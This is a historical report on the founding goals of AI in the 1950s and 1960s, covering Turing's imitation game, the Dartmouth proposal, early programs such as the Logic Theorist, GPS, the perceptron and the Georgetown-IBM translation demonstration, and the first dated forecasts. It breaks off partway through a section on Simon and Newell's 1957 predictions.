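# The 1950s goals for machine intelligence: what was promised, how it was judged, and what it tells the debate over AGI

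## What the founders set out to build

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named research field in the mid-1950s, when a few dozen mathematicians, engineers and psychologists, most of them in the United States, set out to make computers do things that had until then required a human mind. Between 1950 and 1970 they described the machines they meant to build, and some predicted dates, several of which they missed. People who argue today about how far and how soon AI will advance often cite that record, usually as a warning against optimism, but their version does not always match what the founders wrote.

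This report uses two names for the goal. Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, about as well as they do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the current name for roughly the same goal. The term came into use in the late 1990s, and researchers define it in several competing ways.

### Turing's question

In 1950 stored-program computers were new. Engineers had completed the first ones only in 1949, as the mathematician John McCarthy (2006) recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop*. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so people can give it a new job by loading new instructions, without rewiring it.

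Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained to the readers of a philosophy journal why a digital computer was more than a fast calculator. Each of its instructions was trivial, such as adding the number in memory position 6809 to the number in position 4302. Another kind of instruction made the machine jump to a different instruction if some position held a zero and otherwise carry on in order, which let it repeat a sequence until some condition held. But a computer of this design, with enough memory and speed, can mimic any other machine that moves between separate, definite states. The same computer could therefore take on each new task with a new program, and nobody would need to design a new machine for it.

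Turing found the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" unhelpful, so he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, to find out which is which. The answers are typewritten so that voices don't reveal who is speaking. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he restated the question with a man in the woman's role. Most subsequent versions of this "imitation game" set a machine against a human, regardless of sex.

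Turing used a typewriter in the test to separate physical from intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The question-and-answer format also allows questions on almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and gets the answer wrong by a hundred. The error was presumably deliberate, since Turing later says that a machine playing the game would introduce mistakes so that its accuracy did not reveal it.

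The game can show that a machine thinks but not that it doesn't, since a machine might think quite unlike a person and so play badly. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it would not matter if a machine did play well. He had less patience with the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had held in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks either, and that people ordinarily avoid the difficulty by politely assuming that everyone does. An examiner who questions a student aloud to find out whether the student understands or has only memorised is playing a version of the game.

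Turing thought the remaining problem was mainly one of programming. The Manchester computer he worked with could store about 165,000 binary digits. He would have been surprised if playing the imitation game well needed more than 10⁹, half of what he estimated the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to hold, and he doubted that it needed faster machines. At his own pace of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people could write that much in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 comes to roughly 1.1 × 10⁹) if they discarded nothing. To speed this up, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He gave a date for a modest version of the test, but none for his larger hope that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is essentially what is now called human-level AI.

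### Symbols and neurons

Researchers who wanted to build such a machine could start from reasoning or from the brain. Symbolic AI started from reasoning, with programs that manipulate explicit symbols, such as the formulas of logic, by coded rules. The brain-based approach used neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. The historical survey *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) associates the symbolic approach with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who tried to reverse-engineer reasoning and problem-solving. It associates the neural approach with Warren McCulloch and Frank Rosenblatt, who studied what interconnected nerve cells can compute.

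In the early 1950s, neural network research had produced more than the work of Newell and Simon, who started only in 1954. Marvin Minsky had helped build a simple neural network learning machine in 1950, as a Harvard undergraduate, and later wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. Even so, McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, dated the first continuous work on AI with stored-program computers to Newell and Simon's start, and thought Newell deserved to be called the field's first computer-based professional. He said others had written papers, but as a sideline.

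### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy was then an assistant professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He spent the summer of 1955 at IBM, in the department of Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design the company's 701 computer. The two recruited Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the four applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money to bring ten people together for two months the following summer. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), is dated 31 August and is the founding document of the field. They asked for $13,500, most of it for salaries.

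McCarthy chose the name with some care. He and Shannon had been editing a volume called *Automata Studies*, and few of the papers submitted had much to do with making machines behave intelligently. He wanted a blunt title for the summer project that would, in his phrase, nail the flag to the mast. Grace Solomonoff adds in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that McCarthy also wanted to keep clear of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, so that he would not have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

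The four proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, learning included, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They treated this Dartmouth conjecture as a working assumption, offered no proof of it, and attached no date to it. The conjecture does not favour one line of research, since an exact description of how nerve cells learn would satisfy it as well as a set of logical rules would. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

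Seven problems followed, and under several of them the authors were frank about how little they had.

1. Automatic computers. Existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".
2. Programming a computer to use a language. A large part of thought might consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. Nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples.
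3. Neuron nets. The question was how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Several groups had partial results.
4. The size of a calculation. If a machine can check a proposed answer mechanically, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. That is inefficient, and the authors wanted a theory of complexity with which to measure how inefficient.
5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, and some schemes deserved further study. The topic, which later gave rise to a whole literature on machines escaping human control, got three sentences.
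6. Abstractions. The authors wanted to classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by an injection of randomness under the guidance of intuition. The authors thought this conjecture fairly attractive and clearly incomplete.

The remark about programs in the first item agrees with Turing's view of five years earlier. If the machines were nearly good enough already, progress depended on ideas, and a few clever people might have those in a summer. But the fourth item gives reason to doubt this. The authors had only partial results on how to measure the amount of computing that a problem requires, so their confidence in existing machines was a judgement they could not check by calculation. In the fourth item they were also pointing to what researchers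 came to call the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Better programs could only partly relieve this difficulty.

Each of the four also described what he planned to work on, and these statements show what they expected better than the opening paragraph does. Shannon, who warned that he might not manage the full two months, wanted to start with simple environments and simple models of the brain and progress gradually, leaving theorem-proving, music and chess for later. McCarthy planned to try to design an artificial language in which a computer could form conjectures and refer to its own progress, as a speaker of English can.

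Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. One could copy how the brain does it, or choose a class of problems that require originality and try to write a program to solve them. McCarthy and colleagues printed his estimate that either approach would probably succeed eventually, though he could not tell which would succeed first or how many "years or generations" the work would take. He had mostly tried the first approach, simulating nerve nets on IBM's computers. The simulations had taught him something about nets but had not yet given him a way to solve problems that require originality.

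Minsky had in mind a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and test actions in that model before attempting them in the world. He hoped to have a model of this machine "fairly close to the stage of programming" by the summer of 1956.

### What they promised

That last sentence is often retold as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer, which the founders failed to keep. Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, says the participants gathered to solve the problem of intelligent machines, and that research funding dried up when the workshop failed to deliver. To show McCarthy's confidence, she quotes him as hoping for a model close to programming by summer 1956, but the words are Minsky's. He was describing one learning machine that he had been studying for some time, and even if all had gone as he hoped, it would not yet have been programmed by then.

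McCarthy and his three colleagues jointly told the foundation that a carefully selected group, working together for a summer, could make a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems. They gave no date for a complete machine.

The common story is partly right. Melanie Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, describes the organisers as optimistic and their goals as ambitious, and both descriptions are fair. The essay *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* goes further, arguing that a rational reader in 1955 should have concluded that AI was probably imminent, given who wrote the proposal and how fast computers were advancing on tasks that seemed very hard. McCarthy wrote in 2006 that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI at Dartmouth, which is much more than he had put in writing at the time, but still less than expecting to achieve it there.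 The proposal is decent evidence of optimism, but it does not belong on a list of missed deadlines. Its one commitment was so loosely worded that almost any solid result would have met it.

### The summer of 1956

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, slightly more than half of what the four had requested. Robert Morison, who handled the application, wrote to McCarthy that his colleagues found the field hard to grasp and would make only a "modest gamble".

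In 2006 McCarthy listed the funding shortfall among the reasons the summer did not go as planned. His main reason was that the participants all had their own research agendas and would not be deflected from them, so they came at different times and stayed for different lengths of time. *The Dartmouth Conference*, his earlier recollection, supports that ranking. He doubted there that the group had even spent the whole $7,500, and regretted that the money had arrived only in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer.

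Grace Solomonoff, working mainly from the notebooks of Ray Solomonoff, a participant, dates the Dartmouth workshop from about 18 June to 17 August 1956 and counts twenty people who came at some point. Only Ray Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. On a normal day between three and eight people met on the top floor of the mathematics department; in the week of 16 July there were four. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others about taking up chess as a common project, but no group project came of the discussion. Minsky strongly opposed chess, Shannon doubted that it had much to do with the problem, Arthur Samuel of IBM thought checkers would do as well, and Rochester was willing to go along if nobody had a better idea.

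Newell and Simon stayed only a few days, but McCarthy called them "the stars of the show". They brought the Logic Theorist, a program they had developed with Cliff Shaw to prove theorems in symbolic logic, and compared its output with records of students manipulating the same kind of formulas by rule. The only other participant with results from a working program was Samuel, whose program played checkers. McCarthy recalled in his 1987 account that he and Minsky "had theories".

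Both programs were under way before the workshop met, so they hardly count as the advance the proposal had predicted. McCarthy called the workshop's direct scientific results meager, though perhaps no more so than those of many conferences. Some results took a few years to appear. Rochester took Minsky's idea for a geometry program back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy's interest in the list structures that Newell and Simon used led him to develop the programming language Lisp in 1958.

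The name "artificial intelligence" had more effect. When McCarthy and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory to Jerome Wiesner of MIT in the spring of 1958, he was enthusiastic, though they might have expected puzzlement. After the workshop, McCarthy had also compiled a mailing list of interested people. At the top of the list, he defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Like Turing, he was asking about behavior and not inner experience.

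The summer also moved the field towards symbolic methods. Minsky gave up on neural networks as a route to higher-level ideas, and later said that Ray Solomonoff's paper on how a machine might learn from examples had completely replaced his older approach. Grace Solomonoff stresses this in her account, which she calls a "Ray's eye view", but she too regards Newell and Simon as by far the most influential in bringing about the shift. In his own notes on the summer, Ray Solomonoff wrote that he had learned how poor most thought in the field was, but he allowed that his colleagues might eventually invent a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems".

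## How the first programs worked and where each stopped

Work on the "special problems" that Ray Solomonoff mentioned in his notes was already producing results. By 1960 researchers had written programs that proved theorems in logic, solved puzzles, learned to recognise shapes and translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. All of them worked, but they fell short of the larger goals for different reasons, only some of which a faster computer would have helped with.

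### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had brought to Dartmouth, worked in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The theorems it worked on came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to a textbook extract on the Taylor & Francis website, the program started from five axioms. It could also use theorems that came earlier in *Principia*.

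One way to find a proof is to combine the axioms in every permitted way until the theorem turns up. Nearly everything this produces is useless. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem, using three methods:

- Substitution. Look for an axiom or known theorem that turns into the target when something else replaces its letters.
- Detachment. To prove B, look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and then try to prove A.
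- Chaining. To prove "A implies C", look for a known theorem "A implies B", and then try to prove "B implies C". The same method also works from the other end.

For example, the theorem "(p implies not-p) implies not-p" follows from the axiom "(p or p) implies p". Substituting not-p for p in the axiom gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", and the proof is complete after one substitution. Chaining can prove "p implies p" by starting from the known theorem "p implies (p or p)". That leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which is the same axiom.

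Most theorems take more steps. Whenever detachment or chaining left a new statement to prove, the program added it to a list of subproblems and later tried the same methods on it. It used rules of thumb, such as comparing how many different letters two formulas contain, to skip many unpromising matches. This method, called heuristic search, explores possible steps towards a goal and uses rules of thumb to skip most of them.

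The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a history of the program. One of its proofs was more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. Newell, Shaw and Simon listed the program as a co-author of a short article about the results, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish the article. Their main account, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), presents the program as a way to learn how anyone or anything solves difficult problems.

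The method reached its limit with the other fourteen theorems. At each step, the program can try detachment or chaining with any axiom or earlier theorem, so the number of subproblems grows rapidly with the length of the proof. Learning more theorems makes some proofs shorter, but it also gives the program more to try at each step.

### The General Problem Solver

The same three men then tried to separate the problem-solving method from the subject it was applied to. They first developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, according to Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963). Newell explained that the name expressed an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks, and also reflected that much of the program's organisation did not depend on the task.

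GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the desired one, picked out a difference, and searched for an operation that reduces differences of that type. A table, supplied for each subject, listed which operations were relevant to which differences. If the chosen operation could not be applied to the present situation, GPS set a subgoal of changing the situation so that it could, and used the same procedure on that subgoal.

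Newell's guide follows the program through a small logic problem. The program has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using only permitted rewriting rules.

1. GPS compares the two expressions. Both have "and" as their main connective and contain the same letters, but R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. For a difference in position, the table suggests swapping the two sides. GPS rejects the version of this rule that swaps the sides of an "or", since the expression is an "and", and accepts the version for "and". This gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".
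2. It compares again. The left part now has "implies" where the goal has "or". GPS checks whether this difference is smaller than the one it started with, and goes ahead because it is. The table suggests the rule that turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B". With not-P in place of A the two negations cancel, which gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are still in the wrong order. The swapping rule for "or" fits this time, and gives "(Q or P) and R".
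4. The next comparison finds no differences, so GPS has solved the problem.

The second step's check on the size of the difference matters more in harder problems, where it can stop the program from pursuing subgoals that are no easier than the original goal. GPS also checked whether each new goal or expression duplicated one it already had. Newell pointed out that this run left many of the program's features unused because nothing went wrong.

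For each new subject, somebody had to write what Newell called a task environment, which listed the objects, the operations, the types of difference and their order of importance, and included a table linking differences to operations. In the 1963 version only two were complete, one for logic and one for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. The general core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment 2,100 and the river puzzle 900. The core was general in that it made no reference to either subject. But a large part of being good at a subject is deciding which differences matter and what to do about each, and people had done that in advance.

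Memory also limited GPS. The program soon outgrew the JOHNNIAC, a RAND Corporation computer with 4,096 words of storage, and moved to IBM machines with about 32,000. Around 16,000 of those were left as working space, and each goal took 100 to 150 words, so there was room for roughly 100 to 160 goals, before counting the expressions. Beyond that, the program had to move goals to slower storage. The three rewritings in Newell's example had used ten goals. According to a second textbook extract from Taylor & Francis, GPS could solve simple problems such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, but did not scale up because of the combinatorial explosion.

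### Combinatorial explosion

The explosion sets in quickly. Suppose a problem offers 30 options at each step, roughly what a chess player faces, and a computer examines 10,000 positions a second. Looking four steps ahead means examining 30⁴ positions, or 810,000, which takes about 80 seconds. The table shows the effect of looking further ahead, and of using good rules of thumb to cut the 30 options to three.

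| Steps ahead | Positions with 30 options | Time with 30 options | Time with 3 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 81 seconds | under a hundredth of a second |
| 8 | 656 billion | about 2 years | under a second |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | about 1.7 million years | 53 seconds |
| 24 | 2.8 × 10³⁵ | about 9 × 10²³ years | nearly 11 months |

A faster computer helps surprisingly little. With 30 options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further in the same time. Rules of thumb help far more. In this example, they make a twelve-step search quicker than a four-step search without them. But even with them, search time grows exponentially, so a 24-step search takes most of a year. A program of this kind can therefore do very well on short problems and then fail abruptly on ones that look only a little harder.

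The Dartmouth proposal had asked for a theory that would measure such difficulties, and computer scientists developed much of one in 1971 and 1972. They distinguished methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the length of the problem, such as its square or cube, from methods whose running time grows exponentially. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that the faster kind of method can solve. The class NP contains those for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, the question of whether a group of cities has a round trip shorter than 1,000 miles is in NP because, even if such a route takes a long time to find, anyone who has it can check it by adding up the distances.

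In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the letters in a formula of propositional logic can be labelled true or false so that the whole formula is true. Cook showed how to translate any problem in NP into such a formula without making it much longer, so a quick method for satisfiability would give a quick method for everything in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems, many of them familiar puzzles of scheduling, packing and routing, are as hard as any in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Researchers who had been fighting the combinatorial explosion in separate subjects turned out to have been working on versions of the same problem.

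Satisfiability is also closely related to the Logic Theorist's task of proving theorems in propositional logic. A formula is a theorem exactly when no way of labelling its letters true or false makes its negation true. The obvious check is to try every labelling, but n letters have 2ⁿ labellings, which is about a million for 20 letters and about 10¹⁸ for 60.

The theory does not prove that these problems are out of reach. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so there could still be a quick method for all of them. Even if there is none, NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases as problems get longer. Typical cases may be easier, and nearly optimal answers may be easier to find. Engineers now routinely check chip designs with programs that solve satisfiability problems containing hundreds of thousands of variables. This is possible because formulas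 from real designs have a structure that the programs can exploit. A machine could also match people without solving the hardest cases, since people do not solve them either.

The theorems the Logic Theorist failed to prove contain only a handful of letters each, and a patient student could check any of them by trying every combination of true and false for those letters. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in under three minutes of proving time, using a systematic procedure that did not try to imitate human problem-solvers. The Logic Theorist's failures therefore came from its way of searching, which Newell and Simon had chosen partly because it resembled what people do.

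### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that would learn from examples without anyone giving it rules. His perceptron was a neural network. Its light sensors sent signals through fixed, largely random wiring to a layer of intermediate units. Each intermediate unit was connected to an output unit, and the strength, or weight, of that connection could change. The output unit added up the weights of the active connections and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold.

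Learning consisted of correcting mistakes. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, the machine raised the weights of the connections active at that moment. If it switched on wrongly, the machine lowered them. After a right answer it changed nothing. In symbols, each weight w changes to

w + (t − y)x

where x is the signal on that connection, y is the output that the unit gave and t is the output it should have given, all of them 0 or 1. The threshold can be treated as one more weight.

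In the Mark I, the purpose-built version, small motors made these changes by turning hundreds of variable resistors, as *The machine that learned too early* (2026) describes. The Mark I viewed its examples through a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. It learned to tell squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy and squares from diamonds with 100%. After twenty training examples, it could separate the letters X and E without error.

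The Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, introduced the perceptron to the public at a press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958. Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704. According to the *New York Times*, the computer read cards with squares marked on either the left or the right and began to tell them apart after about fifty trials. The same article reported that the Navy expected the device to be the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, though the demonstration gave no evidence about most of these abilities.

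Rosenblatt's own claims were inconsistent. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* quotes his suggestion that perceptrons might one day explore other planets. But *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) reproduces an interview in which he said that love, hope and despair were beyond the machine. It also reproduces a 1960 answer in which he described his subject as networks whose parts resemble biological neurons, though they are "not necessarily better".

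His method came with a guarantee that the Logic Theorist and GPS lacked. If any set of weights gets all the training examples right, the correction rule will find such a set after a limited number of mistakes. The mathematician Albert Novikoff published a proof in 1962, as KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* notes. The idea is to treat the weights as an arrow w that starts at zero length, and compare it with w*, an arrow of length 1 that classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ. Let R be the length of the longest example. Each correction increases the overlap between w and w* (their inner product) by at least γ, and increases the squared length of w by at most R². After M corrections, the overlap is at least Mγ and the length of w is at most R√M. The overlap can't be greater than the length of w, so Mγ ≤ R√M, and M is at most (R/γ)².

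Some tasks have no suitable weights. The simplest is "exclusive or", where the unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is active. We can call the two weights a and b and the threshold θ.

- With neither input active the total is 0, and the unit must stay off, so θ is at least 0.
- With only the first active it must switch on, so a is greater than θ.
- With only the second active it must switch on, so b is greater than θ.
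- With both active it must stay off, so a + b is at most θ.

The second and third conditions give a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth. Training therefore cannot succeed, because no values of a, b and θ meet all four conditions.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is active, another switches on only if both are, and a third switches on if the first is on and the second is off. But the perceptron rule could not train such a network. It corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right answer, and the examples give right answers only for the final output, not for the units in between.

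Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert worked out the limits of perceptrons in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They asked how many points of the picture the machine's fixed intermediate units need to be connected to. They proved that at least one unit has to be connected to every point to decide whether the number of lit points is odd. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece also takes units connected to more and more points as the picture grows. So a perceptron cannot do these tasks by adding up evidence from many small patches, a method that had been much of its appeal. Popular accounts often reduce the book to the claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive or, but Rosenblatt's machine could compute it if one of its intermediate units responded to the right combination of the two inputs.

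In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert said they expected the extension to networks with several layers of adjustable weights to be sterile, but they called this an intuitive judgement that research should settle. Many readers took the book as a proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, although it contained no proof that multilayer networks would fail.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, treats the episode as a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He argues that, in general, the winning side's technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy, so it cannot explain why the controversy closed. This is hard to accept for the theorems, which are true regardless of who won. It fits much better the generalisation from networks with one adjustable layer to all neural networks,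 which no theorem supported. By the time researchers popularised a practical way to train intermediate layers in the mid-1980s, a generation of students had learned that the question was settled.

### Translation with six rules

The Georgetown-IBM demonstration came before all of these, on 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed in more than sixty Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 printed them in English. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the system from surviving accounts. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. The linguist Paul Garvin designed the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

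The dictionary had 250 entries, some for whole words and some for stems or endings. Each entry gave one or two English equivalents and number codes that determined which of six rules applied and what to look for in the neighbouring entries. The rules could choose between two equivalents, reverse the order of two items, or leave things as they were. One of the sentences was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the computer check the next entry for the number 221 or 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the computer chose the second equivalent, "angle". The ending also produced the word "of", which another rule placed before "angle". If the ending had been *-ya*, the computer would have chosen "coal".

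The rule makes proper use of a real fact about Russian. Other codes served only to produce the right translation of a particular sentence. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the code of the item before it. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears" because in one of the sentences Vladimir appears for work late in the morning, while "law" and "understanding" had the code for "constitutes". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the program chose "constitutes" based on the code for "compounds", the word next to the verb. Hutchins calls this a bit of trickery.

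The system did not identify nouns, verbs or subjects, and its rules checked only adjacent items. The sentences included no questions or negatives, none had more than one clause, and almost all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator into English must decide where to put "the" and "a". Garvin used very few articles and coded each one individually.

Members of the Georgetown group later denied that the demonstration had been a deception, and Hutchins largely agrees about the chemistry sentences. The program ran, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated many more sentences like "They produce alcohol out of potatoes", as long as they followed the same few patterns. But he sees no way to extend the part that handled sentences on general subjects, which were the ones newspapers mostly quoted. Dostert, however, estimated that about a hundred rules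 might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general, as Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 to study the prospects for machine translation, came to believe that adding grammar rules would not be enough to solve its problems. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he asked how a computer would translate the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a very simple story. Little John is looking for his toy box, finally finds it in the pen, and is very happy.

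"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing. The sentence has the same grammar on either reading, so grammar can't help. Looking at nearby words isn't enough either. Bar-Hillel pointed out that a program that used the word "inkstand" to pick the writing sense in "The pen was in the inkstand" would get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are.

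His colleagues usually replied that one could give the computer this knowledge. Bar-Hillel called that chimerical, because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts but infer them when they need them. He conceded that a machine might conceivably do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed how.

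Bar-Hillel showed that good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, which no system had in 1960. He went further and claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning. That was a judgement about what programs people would think of, and it was wrong. Present-day language models handle the sentence easily because they have learned a great deal of this knowledge from text, without anyone compiling an encyclopedia.

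He was more cautious about how often the problem arises, allowing that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers and absent from some. But as long as they turn up occasionally, a human editor has to check the output if it is to be as good as a qualified translator's. He therefore recommended systems in which people and machines shared the work, and he argued in one section of his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), that commercial systems of this kind were attainable in the near future.

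Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misleads people. A Russian sentence of twenty words, most of them with two or more possible translations, might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, only about eighty (3⁴) renderings remain. The work looks nearly done, but the program has settled the easy words, and the others may need a different kind of method. He borrowed the term "80% fallacy" for this mistake, since the last 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent may never be solved.

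### Why the results were encouraging

Bar-Hillel's warning was available by 1960, so it was possible to know better by then. Still, the people who built these programs had good reasons to be encouraged.

The researchers had started from almost nothing. By Hutchins's account, the Georgetown system was the first substantial attempt to program a computer for something other than arithmetic, and Sheridan even had to decide for himself how to represent letters of the alphabet. Within a few years, programs could find proofs, solve puzzles and learn from examples. Most educated people in 1950 would have considered proving a theorem in *Principia* better evidence of intelligence than knowing that a toy box does not fit inside a fountain pen. It was reasonable to expect that a machine that could prove theorems would soon handle everyday knowledge too.

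The programs also supported Turing and the Dartmouth group's existing belief that computers were powerful enough and mainly lacked good programs. The Logic Theorist improved on one of Russell and Whitehead's proofs using very little memory by today's standards. GPS applied the same core to two unrelated subjects, a first step toward generality. A theorem showed that the perceptron would learn anything its design allowed. When the Association for Computing Machinery gave Newell and Simon its Turing Award, it accurately credited them with developing heuristic search and means-ends analysis and with demonstrating that these methods were sufficient to solve interesting problems (citation printed with Newell and Simon, 1976).

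Above all, each program seemed to fall short only because it needed more of something, such as memory or dictionary entries. GPS ran out of memory, and computers with more memory were on the way. The Georgetown dictionary had 250 entries, and there was no obvious reason it could not have 20,000. This diagnosis was sometimes correct, as with the chemistry sentences. But a program that needs twice the memory can fail in much the same way as one that needs a different method, and before 1971 there was little theory to tell them apart. The makers could have found out only by building larger versions, and the early results were a good reason to do so. Those results were much weaker evidence of how long the work would take, but some of the same people soon published predictions about that.

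## The dated forecasts and what they said in context

The best-known predictions of the period come from Turing, Simon, Newell and Minsky. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, also gave dates for a machine that would design better machines. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the original predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of the famous predictions claimed.

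| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of the imitation game, an average interrogator identifies the computer correctly at most 70% of the time | About 2000 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion, proves an important new theorem and writes music that critics value; most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs | 1967 |
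| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few areas of intellect remain beyond machines | "Within a generation" |

Minsky's two forecasts are about human-level AI. Readers disagree about whether Simon's 1960 forecast is, and the others concern narrower achievements.

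### Turing's fifty years

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game well with 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), which he thought sufficient. He defined "well" by the 70% figure in the table, which is the highest success rate the interrogator may have. The machine therefore has to pass for a person in only three games out of ten, whereas an interrogator who guessed blindly would be wrong in five. The interrogators have no special skill, and at ordinary typing speed five minutes allows perhaps two hundred words.

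He made a separate forecast about what people would say, rather than what machines would be able to do. He thought that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing introduced both forecasts as beliefs. He argued that conjectures do no harm as long as the author keeps them apart from proved facts, and that they help by suggesting lines of research.

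### Ten years for chess, theorems, music and psychology

Simon and Newell wrote their talk together. Simon delivered it to the Operations Research Society of America in 1957, and the journal *Operations Research* printed it early in 1958. Operations researchers worked on problems such as production schedules, which they could state in numbers and solve by known methods. Simon argued that most of the important decisions in an organisation are different, according to long extracts from the talk on the economics blog Conversable Economist. For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words that no standard calculation will produce. Simon told his audience that researchers were now learning to program computers for such "ill-structured" problems, and that intuition, insight and learning were no longer exclusive to people.

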